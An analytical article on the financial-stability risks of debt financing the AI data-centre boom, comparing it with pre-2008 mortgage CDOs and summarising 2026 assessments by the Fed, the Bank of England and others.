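Hedge funds are closer to the banks of 2007. Their borrowing had reached its highest level since the Fed's data began in 2013 and was concentrated in a small number of funds. They borrow for many kinds of trades, including in government bonds, so most of this borrowing is not AI debt. But a hedge fund that loses money on AI shares may have to sell other assets.

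Banks have divided some data-centre debt into slices, but there is little sign that they have pooled the riskier slices and divided them again, the step that caused most of the losses on CDOs. Without it, an investor who underestimates a data centre's risk by a few percentage points should lose a similar share of the investment rather than half of it.

The biggest risk with AI debt seems to be that many borrowers could default at once. Suppose an investor holds the debt of ten data centres, each with a 5 per cent chance of default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of three or more is about 1 per cent. If one AI lab rents all ten, has a 5 per cent chance of failing, and would cause them all to default if it failed, the chance of ten defaults is 5 per cent. Many AI loans depend on the same few tenants, above all OpenAI and Anthropic, and the failure of either would probably lower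 data-centre rents everywhere.

Guarantees protect lenders from this but move the risk to a few large companies. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) reports the Fed's view that big technology companies could absorb losses from weaker firms, and so have more at risk than their balance sheets show. Before 2008 the insurance company AIG played a similar role by insuring banks' CDOs. Its contracts required it to hand over cash as soon as the CDOs' market value fell, and it ran out of money long before most of them had defaulted. Meta's guarantee is safer for Meta because it comes due only if Meta leaves. Nvidia has less control over its $105 billion guarantee of OpenAI's rent, which comes due if OpenAI can't pay.

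### What the central banks concluded

Michael Barr, a Fed governor, said in November 2026 that direct losses on AI debt worried him less than other dangers, because the debt behind the boom was still limited and the largest banks had strong capital (EconoTimes, *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion*, 2026). He was more concerned that hedge funds would have to sell assets quickly after a sharp fall in prices. He also warned that nobody can easily tell who would bear the losses, which could make a sell-off worse.

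The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) takes a more pessimistic view of contagion, saying that "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" AI financing is making trouble in one part of the financial system more likely to spread to another. It also found that spillovers between markets had been limited so far and that the British system had coped well. This is mildly reassuring because AI shares had fallen sharply that month, but the system had not faced the much harder test of a large AI borrower defaulting.

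The two central banks agree on the scale of the problem. The Bank of England puts the hyperscalers' potential exposure at just over $4 trillion, which includes debt, leases, purchase commitments and guarantees, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). The Fed's figures for a slightly different group of companies, $3 trillion of commitments and $800 billion of debt, total $3.8 trillion. The central banks disagree more about the consequences. Barr emphasises that the banks can take losses, while the Bank of England emphasises that more firms now depend on one another. The IMF's warning about "wrong-way risk" is closer to the Bank of England's view.

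In a survey for the Fed in September and October, 87 per cent of 23 contacts at banks, funds and other firms named AI as a risk to financial stability, up from 50 per cent in the spring. But they expected cyberattacks and trouble over government debt to have worse consequences than AI, according to Yicai.

AI could also cause a recession without a banking crisis. Barr noted that disappointing returns would reduce investment and consumer spending. Gita Gopinath, formerly second-in-command at the IMF, estimated in October 2025 that a share crash as severe as the dot-com crash would cost American households about $20 trillion. If she is right, such a crash could do more harm than any likely losses on AI debt.

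### When the CDO comparison would fit better

The comparison with CDOs would be much stronger if banks began to build new securities from the riskier slices of data-centre debt, especially if rating agencies treated data centres in different places as independent risks. It would also be stronger if buyers used short-term loans, or if banks kept the senior tranches themselves, as Citigroup and UBS did with mortgage CDOs. Any of these could happen within a year or two, because such markets can grow as fast as the one for mortgage CDOs did.

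The comparison with mortgage debt would be weaker if data centres had a wider range of tenants, if borrowers repaid their loans while the chips were still valuable, and if fuller disclosure showed who had guaranteed what. The Bank of England is testing how private lenders would cope with a severe shock, and it plans to publish the full results in the second quarter of 2027.

Lenders have also become more careful, unlike in the last years of the mortgage boom. CleanSpark, which is developing a data centre for Meta, had to offer investors large concessions to borrow in September 2026, according to The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets*. Stricter terms protect lenders on new loans and should stop some weak projects. They also make it harder for companies that have already borrowed to refinance, which could cause defaults on loans from 2025.
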